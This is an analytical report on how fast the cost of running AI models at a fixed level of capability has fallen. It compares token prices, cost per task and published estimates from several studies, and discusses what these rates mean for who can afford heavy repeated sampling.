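# The falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability

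## What it costs to run an AI model, and what the question is

Companies that sell access to AI models charge for each use, and the price of any given level of performance has fallen steeply for about as long as the market has existed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the price falls about 13-fold a year. Most other estimates range from 2-fold to 1,000-fold. The rate also matters to people who aren't customers of these companies. A model that fails at a task on the first try may succeed if someone runs it hundreds or thousands of times and keeps the best result. If the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, the price of all those runs is a barrier, and how long it remains one depends on how fast the price falls.

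### Tokens, prices and the bill for one answer

A developer trains a model once, then runs it every time a user asks it a question. Running the trained model is called inference. The developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but inference costs money every time, so ten times the use costs about ten times as much.

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often less than a word. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Providers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, with one price for input (everything the model reads) and a higher one for output (everything it writes). In late September 2026, OpenAI's prices varied a hundredfold, from $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with GPT-6 Luna to $10 and $50 with GPT-6 Astra. A third, much lower price covers cached input, which is text that the provider has already processed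 and kept. To calculate the total charge, the provider multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's price and adds the results.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. A user might send it a question of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words including background material, and the model might write 20,000 tokens before it finishes.

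- Input: 2,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.016
- Output: 20,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.80
- One answer: $0.816

Someone who asks the same question 1,000 times pays 1,000 times as much, or $816. Caching the question cuts the price of rereading it to $0.40 per million tokens, but that saves only about $15 over the whole run, because nearly all of the bill is output. The choice of model makes far more difference:

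| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One answer | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0102 | $10.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.204 | $204 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.816 | $816 |

OpenAI's rival Anthropic also charges $8 and $40, at the top of this range, for its best generally available model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It charges twice that for a faster version of the service.

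The table assumes that all three models write the same amount, but in practice they do not. A reasoning model is trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, and the user pays for that reasoning at the output price. Most of a 20,000-token answer is this reasoning. Buyers therefore care about the cost per task, which is the token price times the tokens used, summed over everything that goes into one task.

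Token price and cost per task can change differently because the number of tokens per task also changes. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 at 2.5 times the current token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used a third of the tokens on a set of coding tests, so a task cost about the same as before. On the company's broader suite, the Intelligence Index, the saving in tokens was too small to offset the higher price. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that across the market as a whole, token prices fell, but reasoning models raised the number of tokens per task even faster, and the price of a completed task stopped falling. This seems to conflict with the 13-fold fall, which is also in cost per question. Part of the gap may come from method, since Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way of reaching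 a given score, whereas Zhu's data include the posted prices of 3,208 models.

Input also makes up a good part of real bills. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, one run of GPT-6 Astra through an earlier version of the Intelligence Index cost $3,013.30, and the model generated 42 million output tokens. At $50 per million, the output cost $2,100. Most of the other $900 or so presumably went on input.

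Users can run some models without a provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it for the cost of the machines and electricity. No provider can refuse these users' requests. Anthropic, by contrast, automatically passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models.

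A model's score on a first attempt is seldom the best it can achieve. Elicitation means getting more out of an existing model through better prompts, added tools, longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Most elicitation adds tokens, and repeated attempts add the most. Repeated sampling means running the model many times on one task and selecting among the results. This requires a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a correct attempt from a wrong one, such as a program test, a checker for mathematical proofs or a person. People usually also set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one task. The cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts, but it takes experiments to find out how quickly the chance of success rises.

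### Fixed capability and the frontier

To ask how fast AI is getting cheaper, one has to say what it is that gets cheaper. The method that most studies use begins with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and a score on it. For each date, the researcher lists the models then on sale, strikes out those that score lower, and takes the cheapest of the rest. In symbols, if *s* is the chosen score and *t* the date,

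C(*s*, *t*) = the lowest cost per task among models on sale at *t* that score at least *s*.

The fixed-capability cost is the cost per task of running AI at a fixed level of capability. The annual factor is the number that cost is divided by over a year, so 10× a year means the cost falls to one tenth in twelve months. Some studies use the token price instead of the cost per task, which is simpler but leaves out changes in how much the models write.

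Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example in which both the number of tokens and the price per token changed. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold.

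Frontier cost is the cost of running the most capable model available at a given date. It can rise while fixed-capability cost falls, as happened in the autumn of 2026. The token price of OpenAI's best model rose from $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and later fell to $8 and $40. Meanwhile, the cost of matching GPT-6 Astra dropped. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol had come within a point of it on the Intelligence Index at $0.72 a task, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task.

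Analysts often plot cost against score for every model on sale at a given date. The models that no other model beats on both cost and score make up the cost-performance frontier. The name can be confusing, because a small, cheap model can be on that frontier without being a frontier model.

Any figure for how much cheaper a capability has become applies to one test, and it carries over to other work only as far as the test resembles that work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 points on the version of the Intelligence Index in use when GPT-6 Astra came out. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis published comparisons on a revised set of tests, which put GPT-6 Astra six points ahead. GPT-6 Astra was therefore an expensive way to get an already available score on the first version, but it reached a level that GPT-5.6 Sol could not on the revised one.

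### Converting one rate into another

Studies report the fall by the quarter, by the year, or as a halving time, so similar rates can look different. If the cost falls by a fraction *q* each quarter, (1 − *q*)⁴ of it is left after a year, and the annual factor is 1 ÷ (1 − *q*)⁴. A fall of 47% a quarter leaves 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, of the cost after a year, which is a factor of 12.7, or roughly 13×. Adding the quarterly percentages would give a fall of 188%, which is impossible because a cost can't fall by more than 100%.

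| Annual factor | Fall per quarter | Left after one year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 24% | 33% | 7.6 months |
| 5× | 33% | 20% | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 44% | 10% | 3.6 months |
| 13× | 47% | 8% | 3.2 months |
| 100× | 68% | 1% | 1.8 months |
| 900× | 82% | 0.1% | 1.2 months |

A cost that falls by a factor of *F* over *m* months is equivalent to a fall by a factor of *F* to the power 12/*m* a year, so the threefold saving in eight months on FrontierMath comes to about 5× a year. Economists tend to use log points, which the exponential function converts to factors. Zhu's price index, which adjusts for the quality of the models on sale, fell by 0.73 log points a year. Since e^0.73 is about 2.1, the price roughly halved each year.

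Some drops in cost should not be converted to annual rates. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at 15% of the cost 75 days after Artificial Analysis first reported on GPT-6 Astra. If that pace continued for a full year, the cost would fall by a factor of about 10,000, which is not credible. The calculation compares a flagship at its launch price with the cheap model that followed it, and such a drop does not repeat every eleven weeks. Calculations like this account for part of the disagreement among published rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.23× a year for one mathematics test and 24.5× for another, along with a range of 10× to 1,000× for token prices at different levels of performance.

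The price a buyer pays can differ from what it costs the provider to run the model. A provider may set its price below its own costs to win customers. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol at an openly promotional rate. Such offers make it harder to tell from prices how efficient the technology has become, but price is still the right measure of who can afford to use it, at least while the offer lasts.

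### Two answers about who can afford it

Suppose a model on sale today succeeds at some harmful task only once in a thousand attempts, and a verifier can pick out the success. Who could then carry out the task?

One view is that only rich actors can afford to use weaker models for dangerous tasks by sampling them heavily. A thousand attempts cost a thousand times as much as one, and the cost recurs with every new target. Governments and large companies can pay this, but most individuals cannot, and those who can already have plenty of other means. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument about the economics of AI, which also suggests that such costs will last. Epoch AI summarises and disputes it. Ord argues that many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works largely by enabling it to make good use of longer outputs.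 Because longer outputs cost more on each use, developers cannot spread that cost over their customers as they do the cost of training.

The other answer is that the barrier is real but brief. Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's account but objects that he considers only the best models at the time of their release. By its very rough estimate, the cost of a given capability then falls 5× to 10× a year. In its example, an AI can at first do a piece of software work only for $50,000. At the faster rate, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, compared with $2,000 after two years at the slower rate. At 10× a year, a thousandfold premium for heavy sampling would be gone after three years.

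Epoch AI also cautions that models below a certain size may be unable to do general work as agents, however well their developers train them. Many cheap models are distilled, meaning that a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle and seem to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If that is right, the price of passing a test falls faster than the price of doing the real task it stands for, and the barrier lasts longer than the headline rates imply.

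Under both answers, few people can afford a capability when it first appears at great expense. The answers differ on how long it takes before many can, and on whether the cheaper version is as good as the expensive one. Open-weight models matter here too, because price is most of the remaining barrier to using them. Epoch AI estimated in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

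As an illustration, an individual might spend $1,000 on one project and a small group $100,000. At November 2026 prices, $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 1,225 runs of the question in the worked bill, and $100,000 buys about 122,500 runs. Spent on GPT-6 Luna, $1,000 buys about 98,000 runs, almost as many as the group gets from Astra, the better model. If costs fall 10× a year, $1,000 will buy in two years what $100,000 buys now. If they fall 3× a year, that will take a little over four years. These budgets cover only inference. A project may also need laboratory equipment or skilled people to check the attempts, and those costs may not fall nearly as fast.

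## Studies of the price per token at a fixed test score

The first people to measure the fall used the price per token, because providers publish it, while few records showed how many tokens a model had used on a test. Most of this work dates from late 2024 and early 2025, when reasoning models were new. Later studies mostly use the cost per task. The very high estimates, in which prices fall by a factor in the hundreds each year, come from the early work.

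### Two early estimates

In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Appenzeller (2024) estimated that the price per token at a fixed score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell about 10× a year. Appenzeller took old price lists from the Internet Archive, averaged the input and output prices, and considered only OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models, and Meta's open-weight Llama models hosted by other companies. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42 on MMLU, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the hosting company Together.ai charged $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, which reached the same score, so the price had fallen 1,000-fold. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or roughly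 12× a year.

Appenzeller calculated that, at the new price, a GPT-3-class model could process everything a person would say in a year of talking ten hours a day for about $2. The best model still cost as much as GPT-3 had at launch. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, then its leading model.

Appenzeller admitted several weaknesses in his estimate. Developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose. Some of the scores came from tests in which the model first saw sample questions with answers. He may also have missed cheaper models. Even so, the estimate has held up well. Roodman and Bye estimated a fall of 13× a year using better data from 2023 onwards, and found coarser evidence that prices had been falling at about that rate since November 2021.

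Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8 fell more than 280-fold, from $20.00 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The report gives the period as approximately 18 months, but the two dates are 23 months apart. A 280-fold fall is about 43× a year over 18 months and about 19× a year over 23 months, so the error more than doubles the annual rate. The figure isn't independent of Epoch AI's study, because both prices also appear, with the same models and months, in a table that Epoch AI published with it.

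### Epoch AI's six benchmarks

In March 2025 Epoch AI published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, which applied one method to six benchmarks:

- MMLU, for general knowledge
- GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science
- MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems
- MATH level 5, a set of harder mathematics problems
- HumanEval, for coding
- Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots and the results give each model a rating

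Epoch AI averaged each model's input and output prices, giving the input price three times the weight, so GPT-4, at $30 for input and $60 for output, counted as $37.50. For models that their developers did not sell directly, such as Llama, Epoch AI used the median price among hosts.

Whenever a new model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. Epoch AI then went through the models in order of release and kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that had met it. The result is a descending staircase of successive cheapest models. Through these points Epoch AI fitted a straight line, with time *t* in years and the price *P* on a logarithmic scale:

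ln *P*(*t*) = *a* − *bt*

The annual factor is then e^*b*. A price that falls by the same percentage every month gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a line fitted to the logarithms of the prices matched the data much better than one fitted to the raw prices. Epoch AI discarded any line fitted to fewer than four models.

The rates ran from 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the rate was 40×.

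### The price of GPT-4's science score

The GPT-4 series on GPQA Diamond has six models. The fitted price in the table is the value of Epoch AI's line on each model's release date.

| Model | Release date in the data | Score | Price per million tokens | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 6 November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
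| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 26 February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 4 March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 10 May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | 13 December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted line drops from $53.03 to $0.08 in 1.75 years. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 6.5, so *b* is 6.5 ÷ 1.75, or about 3.7, and the yearly factor is e^3.7, or about 40. The price buyers paid fell less, from $37.50 to $0.12, which is a factor of 313 in 21 months, or about 27× a year. The fitted rate is higher because the line begins above the first price and ends below the last one.

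The price also fell very unevenly. Claude 3 Haiku came out a week after Mistral Large at a twelfth of its price. The price dropped 288-fold in the 14 months to May 2024, then by only one more cent over the next seven months. The same fit to only the first five models gives a fall of about 75× a year. Including Phi 4 lowers that estimate by almost half, because it came out seven months later at nearly the same price.

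The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the original GPT-4 and assumed that it matched the June 2023 version, which had performed similarly on many other tests. The standard error on Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores is around 3 percentage points, and for models that Artificial Analysis had also tested, the two sets of scores differed by 2.9 points on average. Claude 3 Haiku, which scored exactly at the threshold, could therefore be on the list by luck. Removing it barely changes the slope, but a model included by luck is a more serious problem for a line with only four models.

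The 33% threshold is also low, since guessing on a test with four choices per question gets about 25%. The series tracks the price of doing slightly better than chance on hard science questions, so it doesn't show the price of expert scientific help.

### From 9× to 900×

The fitted prices also reveal which series lie at the two ends of the range. The 9× line follows a HumanEval score of 71%, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached in June 2023. It has six models on it and covers 18 months. The 900× line follows GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond and has four models over seven months:

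- GPT-4o, May 2024: $7.50
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: $6.00
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024: $2.19
- Phi 4, December 2024: $0.12

The price fell about 63-fold over those seven months. The rate of 900× a year is extrapolated from the trend line, assuming that the pace would continue for a full year. It also depends heavily on Phi 4, since a line through the first three models gives only about 30× a year. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model on nine of Epoch AI's 21 lines, so the 21 rates are not independent measurements. If Phi 4 was better at tests than at real work, as small models often are, all nine rates share the same error.

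The measured rate of price decline depends on the test, even when the reference model stays the same. Epoch AI's fitted price for matching the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 16 a year on MMLU, 37 on HumanEval, 40 on GPQA Diamond and 76 on Chatbot Arena.

Timing explains more of the spread, since the fastest price drops all began after January 2024. When Epoch AI removed the data from before that month, the median rate rose from 50× to 200×. Epoch AI took this as a sign that price drops had recently accelerated, but said it was less clear whether the fastest ones would persist.

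Roodman and Bye later found a pattern that suggests another explanation. The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75× a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7× a year after two years. A trend line that begins in 2024 and ends in early 2025 covers only the early, fast decline. This can't be the full explanation, because Epoch AI's rates also rose for levels that models had reached before 2024. But the pattern is a good reason not to apply a rate from a capability's first months to later years.

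The LessWrong post *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* also groups models by MMLU score and tracks the lowest price at each level. Its trends change slope around May 2024, when the GPT-4 series above levels off. Among openly licensed models alone, the declines were much smaller and more similar across levels. The post uses current prices for old models, on the grounds that developers rarely change them, so it would miss any price cuts. If the open-licence result is right, the steepest declines came partly from companies' pricing decisions for their own models, and are a weaker guide to the cost of running a model on one's own machines.

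### Cheap, middle and top tiers

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026. The title refers to Moore's law, under which the cost of computing halves about every two years. Du sorted the models by price and market position into three tiers: economy (input price under $0.50 per million tokens), mid ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5). Du then fitted a curve of constant percentage decline to each tier.

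| Tier | Prices in the fit | Time to halve | Annual factor | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 1.9× | 19% |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 years | 1.6× | 31% |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 1.2× | 3% |

Prices in the two lower tiers halved faster than Moore's law would suggest. In the flagship tier, the curve explains almost none of the variation in price, and Du concludes that top prices do not follow a steady decline. One reason is the premium on reasoning models. In four successive quarters, the ratio of a reasoning model's price to the average for other models was 83, 19, 0.5 and 23. The third ratio is below one because the Chinese company DeepSeek had entered with its R1 model at $0.55 per million input tokens, when o1 cost $15. Du's average premium of 31.5 is therefore a poor guide to any particular quarter.

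These rates are much lower than Epoch AI's because Du's tiers do not hold performance fixed. A new model that matches last year's flagship for a few cents is counted as an economy model, so it does not affect the flagship curve. Du illustrates the mid tier with successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. Their price fell 3.7× a year, more than twice as fast as the tier's curve, and GPT-4 is a flagship by Du's own price limits. Du also estimates that the price at equal quality fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about 6× a year. The quality scores are a rough composite, so this estimate is imprecise, but it gives an idea of how much of the gap with Epoch AI's rates disappears when quality is held constant.

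Du also tested for a date when the trend changed and found the strongest break at 1 May 2024, with a *p*-value of 0.005. The test tried many dates and kept the best one, so an ordinary *p*-value overstates the evidence. Still, the date agrees with the bend in the MMLU trends. Du attributes the faster decline afterwards to competition.

Du warns that the gains in access may be concentrated in economy models, while only the richest users can afford the most capable reasoning models. This fairly describes the market on any single day. But a buyer with a small budget who can wait for last year's best performance to reach the economy tier benefits from the much faster price decline that Epoch AI measured at fixed performance.

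### Tokens that the price leaves out

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of the 2025 study because token prices don't reflect how much a model writes. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the tests. The two measures mostly agreed. They differed most at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the token price fell 400× a year and the full cost fell 200×.

The token price was a tolerable stand-in for the cost of running the models of 2023 and 2024. It became a worse one as reasoning models took over difficult work. Epoch AI excludes reasoning models, so its lines leave out the models that someone with a hard task would now choose. The weighting of three parts input to one part output also fits reasoning models badly, because output accounts for most of their cost.

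Epoch AI has since become more cautious about the series. In December 2025 it summarised the finding as a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In a footnote to its February 2026 reply to Toby Ord, it wrote that the study "isn't ideal evidence" because the series leaves out reasoning models, does not account for tasks where longer outputs are useful, and is probably unusually vulnerable to models that developers have tuned to the tests or trained on the answers. Epoch AI instead used a very rough rate of 5× to 10× a year. Estimates based on the cost of whole benchmarks, such as those that *The Price of Progress* cites, also tend to be lower.

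If the price per token fell 900× a year, a thousandfold premium for heavy sampling would disappear in about one year, compared with three years at 10× a year. The one-year figure has little support, because the 900× rate is based on four models over seven months and would have to hold for a full year, on a task where the number of tokens stays the same.

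## Studies of the full cost of reaching a test score

Researchers with records of token use can measure the full cost of reaching a test score. They multiply each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on the test, and some also count failed attempts. Most of their estimates show this cost falling by about 3× to 30× a year, far below the 900× at the top of Epoch AI's range for token prices.

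### The price of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divided the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

*v* = *C* ÷ *R*

The cost-of-pass, *v*, is the average amount a buyer spends to get one correct answer. If attempts are independent, a model that is correct with probability *R* needs 1 ÷ *R* attempts on average, so *v* = *C* ÷ *R*, where *C* is the average cost of one attempt. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.02 an attempt and is right 4% of the time, while an expensive one costs $0.30 and is right 90% of the time. The cost-of-pass is $0.50 for the cheap model and about $0.33 for the expensive one, so the expensive model is the better buy.

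The same formula gives the cost of sampling many attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts of 20,000 output tokens each, a success costs about $816. If a later model has the same token prices but succeeds once in ten attempts, a success costs about $8. For tasks that models can barely do, a better success rate can cut the cost much faster than cheaper tokens can. The formula leaves out the cost of checking the attempts, which may be large if no automatic verifier exists.

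Erol and colleagues tested ten models, released between May 2024 and February 2025, on six sets of problems. A model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass on it, which would make the average infinite too. To avoid this, they added a human expert, whom they assumed to be nearly always right, and counted the cost of the model or the expert, whichever was cheaper, for each problem. The table gives the average cost per problem for five of the models on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition.

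| Model, with an expert as fallback | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $3.38 | $15.33 | $18.58 |
| GPT-4o | $0.96 | $14.01 | $14.07 |
| o1 | $0.90 | $2.85 | $8.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.21 | $3.41 | $14.57 |
| o3-mini | $0.76 | $2.03 | $8.18 |

OpenAI charged far more per token for o1 than for GPT-4o, but an AIME problem cost a fifth as much with o1. Expert fees make up much of the cost in the table. At $60 per million output tokens, o1 would have to generate more than 130,000 tokens for a science question to cost $8.07, so most of that amount is probably fees for questions that o1 couldn't answer.

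To measure the fall over time, Erol and colleagues took the cheapest option for each problem at each date and fitted a curve to the average, with *t* in months:

*V*(*t*) = *a*e^(−*bt*) + *c*

The first term halves every ln 2 ÷ *b* months. That was 2.6 months on MATH-500, a 24.5× fall per year, and 7.1 months on AIME, a 3.2× fall per year.

Those rates apply only to the part of the cost above the floor, *c*, so a cost can approach its floor quickly without falling far. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and the best single model of early 2025, the cost per problem fell about sevenfold on AIME and less than fivefold on MATH-500, even though AIME had the longer halving time. At the same pace, the drops over a full year would be roughly 15× and 9×, much closer together than the published rates.

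Erol and colleagues also tried taking the most common of three or four answers, which uses repeated attempts without a verifier. This did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six sets.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT published *The Price of Progress* in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They covered many more models and a longer period than Erol and colleagues. For each model, they took the lowest price that any provider charged, using the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis' website from April 2024 to November 2025. Scores and token counts came from Epoch AI's benchmark records. The group multiplied prices by token counts to get the cost of running each model through a test once. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs.

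Whenever a model's price changed, the group counted the new price as another data point. GPQA Diamond had 138 points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified had only 21 points from 19 models. For each test, the group then fitted this equation, with *t* in years:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂*t*

The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). It stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 96% counts for as much as one from 50% to 73%. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a given score, and the annual factor by which cost falls is e^(−β₂). On GPQA Diamond, β₂ was about −1.67, so cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year.

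In its main analysis, the group dropped any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The remaining models all extended the cost-performance frontier when they appeared.

| Test | Frontier models | 90% interval | Data points | All models | Open-weight frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 53 | 3.8× | 4.6× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 42 | 7.0× | 4.7× |
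| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 13 | 1.6× | too few models |

*The Price of Progress* summarises these results as 5× to 10× a year, although the AIME estimate is a little higher. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is very weak because its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that costs rose. Even the other intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats several prices of one model as independent observations.

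The rates for all models are lower, by 29% on GPQA Diamond and 40% on the mock AIME. The MIT group attributes this to developers designing many models for speed or for abilities that the test does not measure. Prices fall at the faster rate for a buyer who always takes the best offer. The last column is the better guide for people who run open-weight models themselves. At 4.6× a year, a thousandfold premium takes about four and a half years to disappear.

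The group also sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest models in each. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 a year in the lowest. No trend fit the 40% to 60% band well, because the price there dropped suddenly.

*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons why its rates of decline are lower than those Epoch AI published in 2025. It counts the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, leaves out the market's earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and fits each trend to almost ten times as many models.

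The number of models is the most convincing reason, since Epoch AI's 900× trend included only four models. The argument about the early years does not fit Epoch AI's data well, because the median rate rose when Epoch AI left out prices from before 2024. Counting tokens made little difference in the trends Epoch AI checked, but those trends did not include reasoning models.

### Thirteenfold a year, but slower with age

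Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks over about three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by an average of 13× a year. It fell more slowly on games, by 39% to 43% a quarter (7× to 10× a year), and faster on mathematics, by 50% to 52% a quarter (16× to 19× a year).

How fast the cost falls depends more on how long ago a model first reached the score than on the subject tested. The cost falls at a rate of 75× a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

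If the rate slows steadily between those two points, the cost of a new capability falls tenfold in about seven months and roughly 350-fold in two years, compared with 169-fold at a constant 13× a year. After those two years, another tenfold fall takes about a year and a half, even if the rate slows no further. The average of 13× is therefore too low when a capability first appears and too high two years later.

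The age of a capability may also explain the spread between score bands in *The Price of Progress*. Models reached the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond long before the highest, so comparing the bands largely means comparing old capabilities with new ones. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's test records, but they analyse the data in different ways.

### From 30 cents to $0.0004 a question

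Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that a model they call o3, released on 31 January 2025, could reach that score for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. This 725-fold fall works out to about 80-fold a year, six times their average.

The model was probably o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January 2025, whereas Epoch AI dates the full o3 to 16 April in its capability index. The price is harder to reconcile with o3-mini. At its launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys about 68,000 tokens, which is a lot for one multiple-choice question. If the figure is for the full o3, the fall took about fifteen and a half months, at a rate of about 160× a year.

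The other end of the comparison depends on a single price cut. OpenAI announced on 30 July 2026, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, that Luna would cost 80% less, and attributed the cut to more efficient operation. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* gives the new price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so the old prices were $1 and $6. Ignoring the cost of reading the question, $0.0004 would buy at most 67 output tokens at the old price and 333 at the new one, so Roodman and Bye almost certainly used the new price.

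Without the cut, the fall would have been 145-fold, or about 28× a year. Buyers got the full benefit of the cut, but one company's decision on one day almost tripled the apparent annual rate. This is a good reason to rely on the average across five benchmarks rather than on any single example.

### Coding tests and the newest models

WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and improves it over several rounds. Matching GPT-4's score from June 2023 cost about $0.60 a task at first. With Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released 18 months later, it cost $0.0014, about 430 times less. Across scores from 5% to 55%, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months over the two years to mid-2025, which is a 64-fold fall each year.

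That rate depends on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression, which assumes that all the scatter is in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or 33× a year. Assuming that all the scatter is in the dates gives 1.7 months, or about 146× a year. The two-month figure is a compromise between the two assumptions. *The Price of Progress* uses ordinary regression, so 33× is the fairer number to compare with its results. The choice of method matters even more on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises with about a year of cost data, where the same range of methods gives rates from 31× to about 3,200× a year.

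Even the 33× figure probably overstates the long-run rate of decline, because the WeirdML trends start when a model first reaches each score and so include the steep early fall that Roodman and Bye found. The trends also use summer 2025 prices for models released earlier, which could hide price cuts on open-weight models.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra cost almost seven times as much to run as GPT-6.2 Sol at the same Intelligence Index score. Most of the difference came from Sol's token price, which was a fifth of Astra's for both input and output. The remaining factor of about 1.3 must have come from Sol using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached input.

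Such comparisons hold only within one version of the index. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 a task on an earlier version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added simulated office projects with thousands of source files to the index, and late that month it put the model's cost at $1.99 a task. The newer tests probably need more tokens, which would explain the increase.

In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, Benjamin Dichter tracked the cost of reaching one level of the index through 2026. It fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year, but Dichter estimates a drop of about 30-fold for the past year as a whole.

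### Why the rates differ

| Source | Period | Measure | Sample | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | late 2022 to early 2025 | token price at a fixed score | 21 trends, at least 4 models each | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024 to February 2025 | cost per correct answer, above a floor | 10 models | 3.2× (AIME), 24.5× (MATH-500) |
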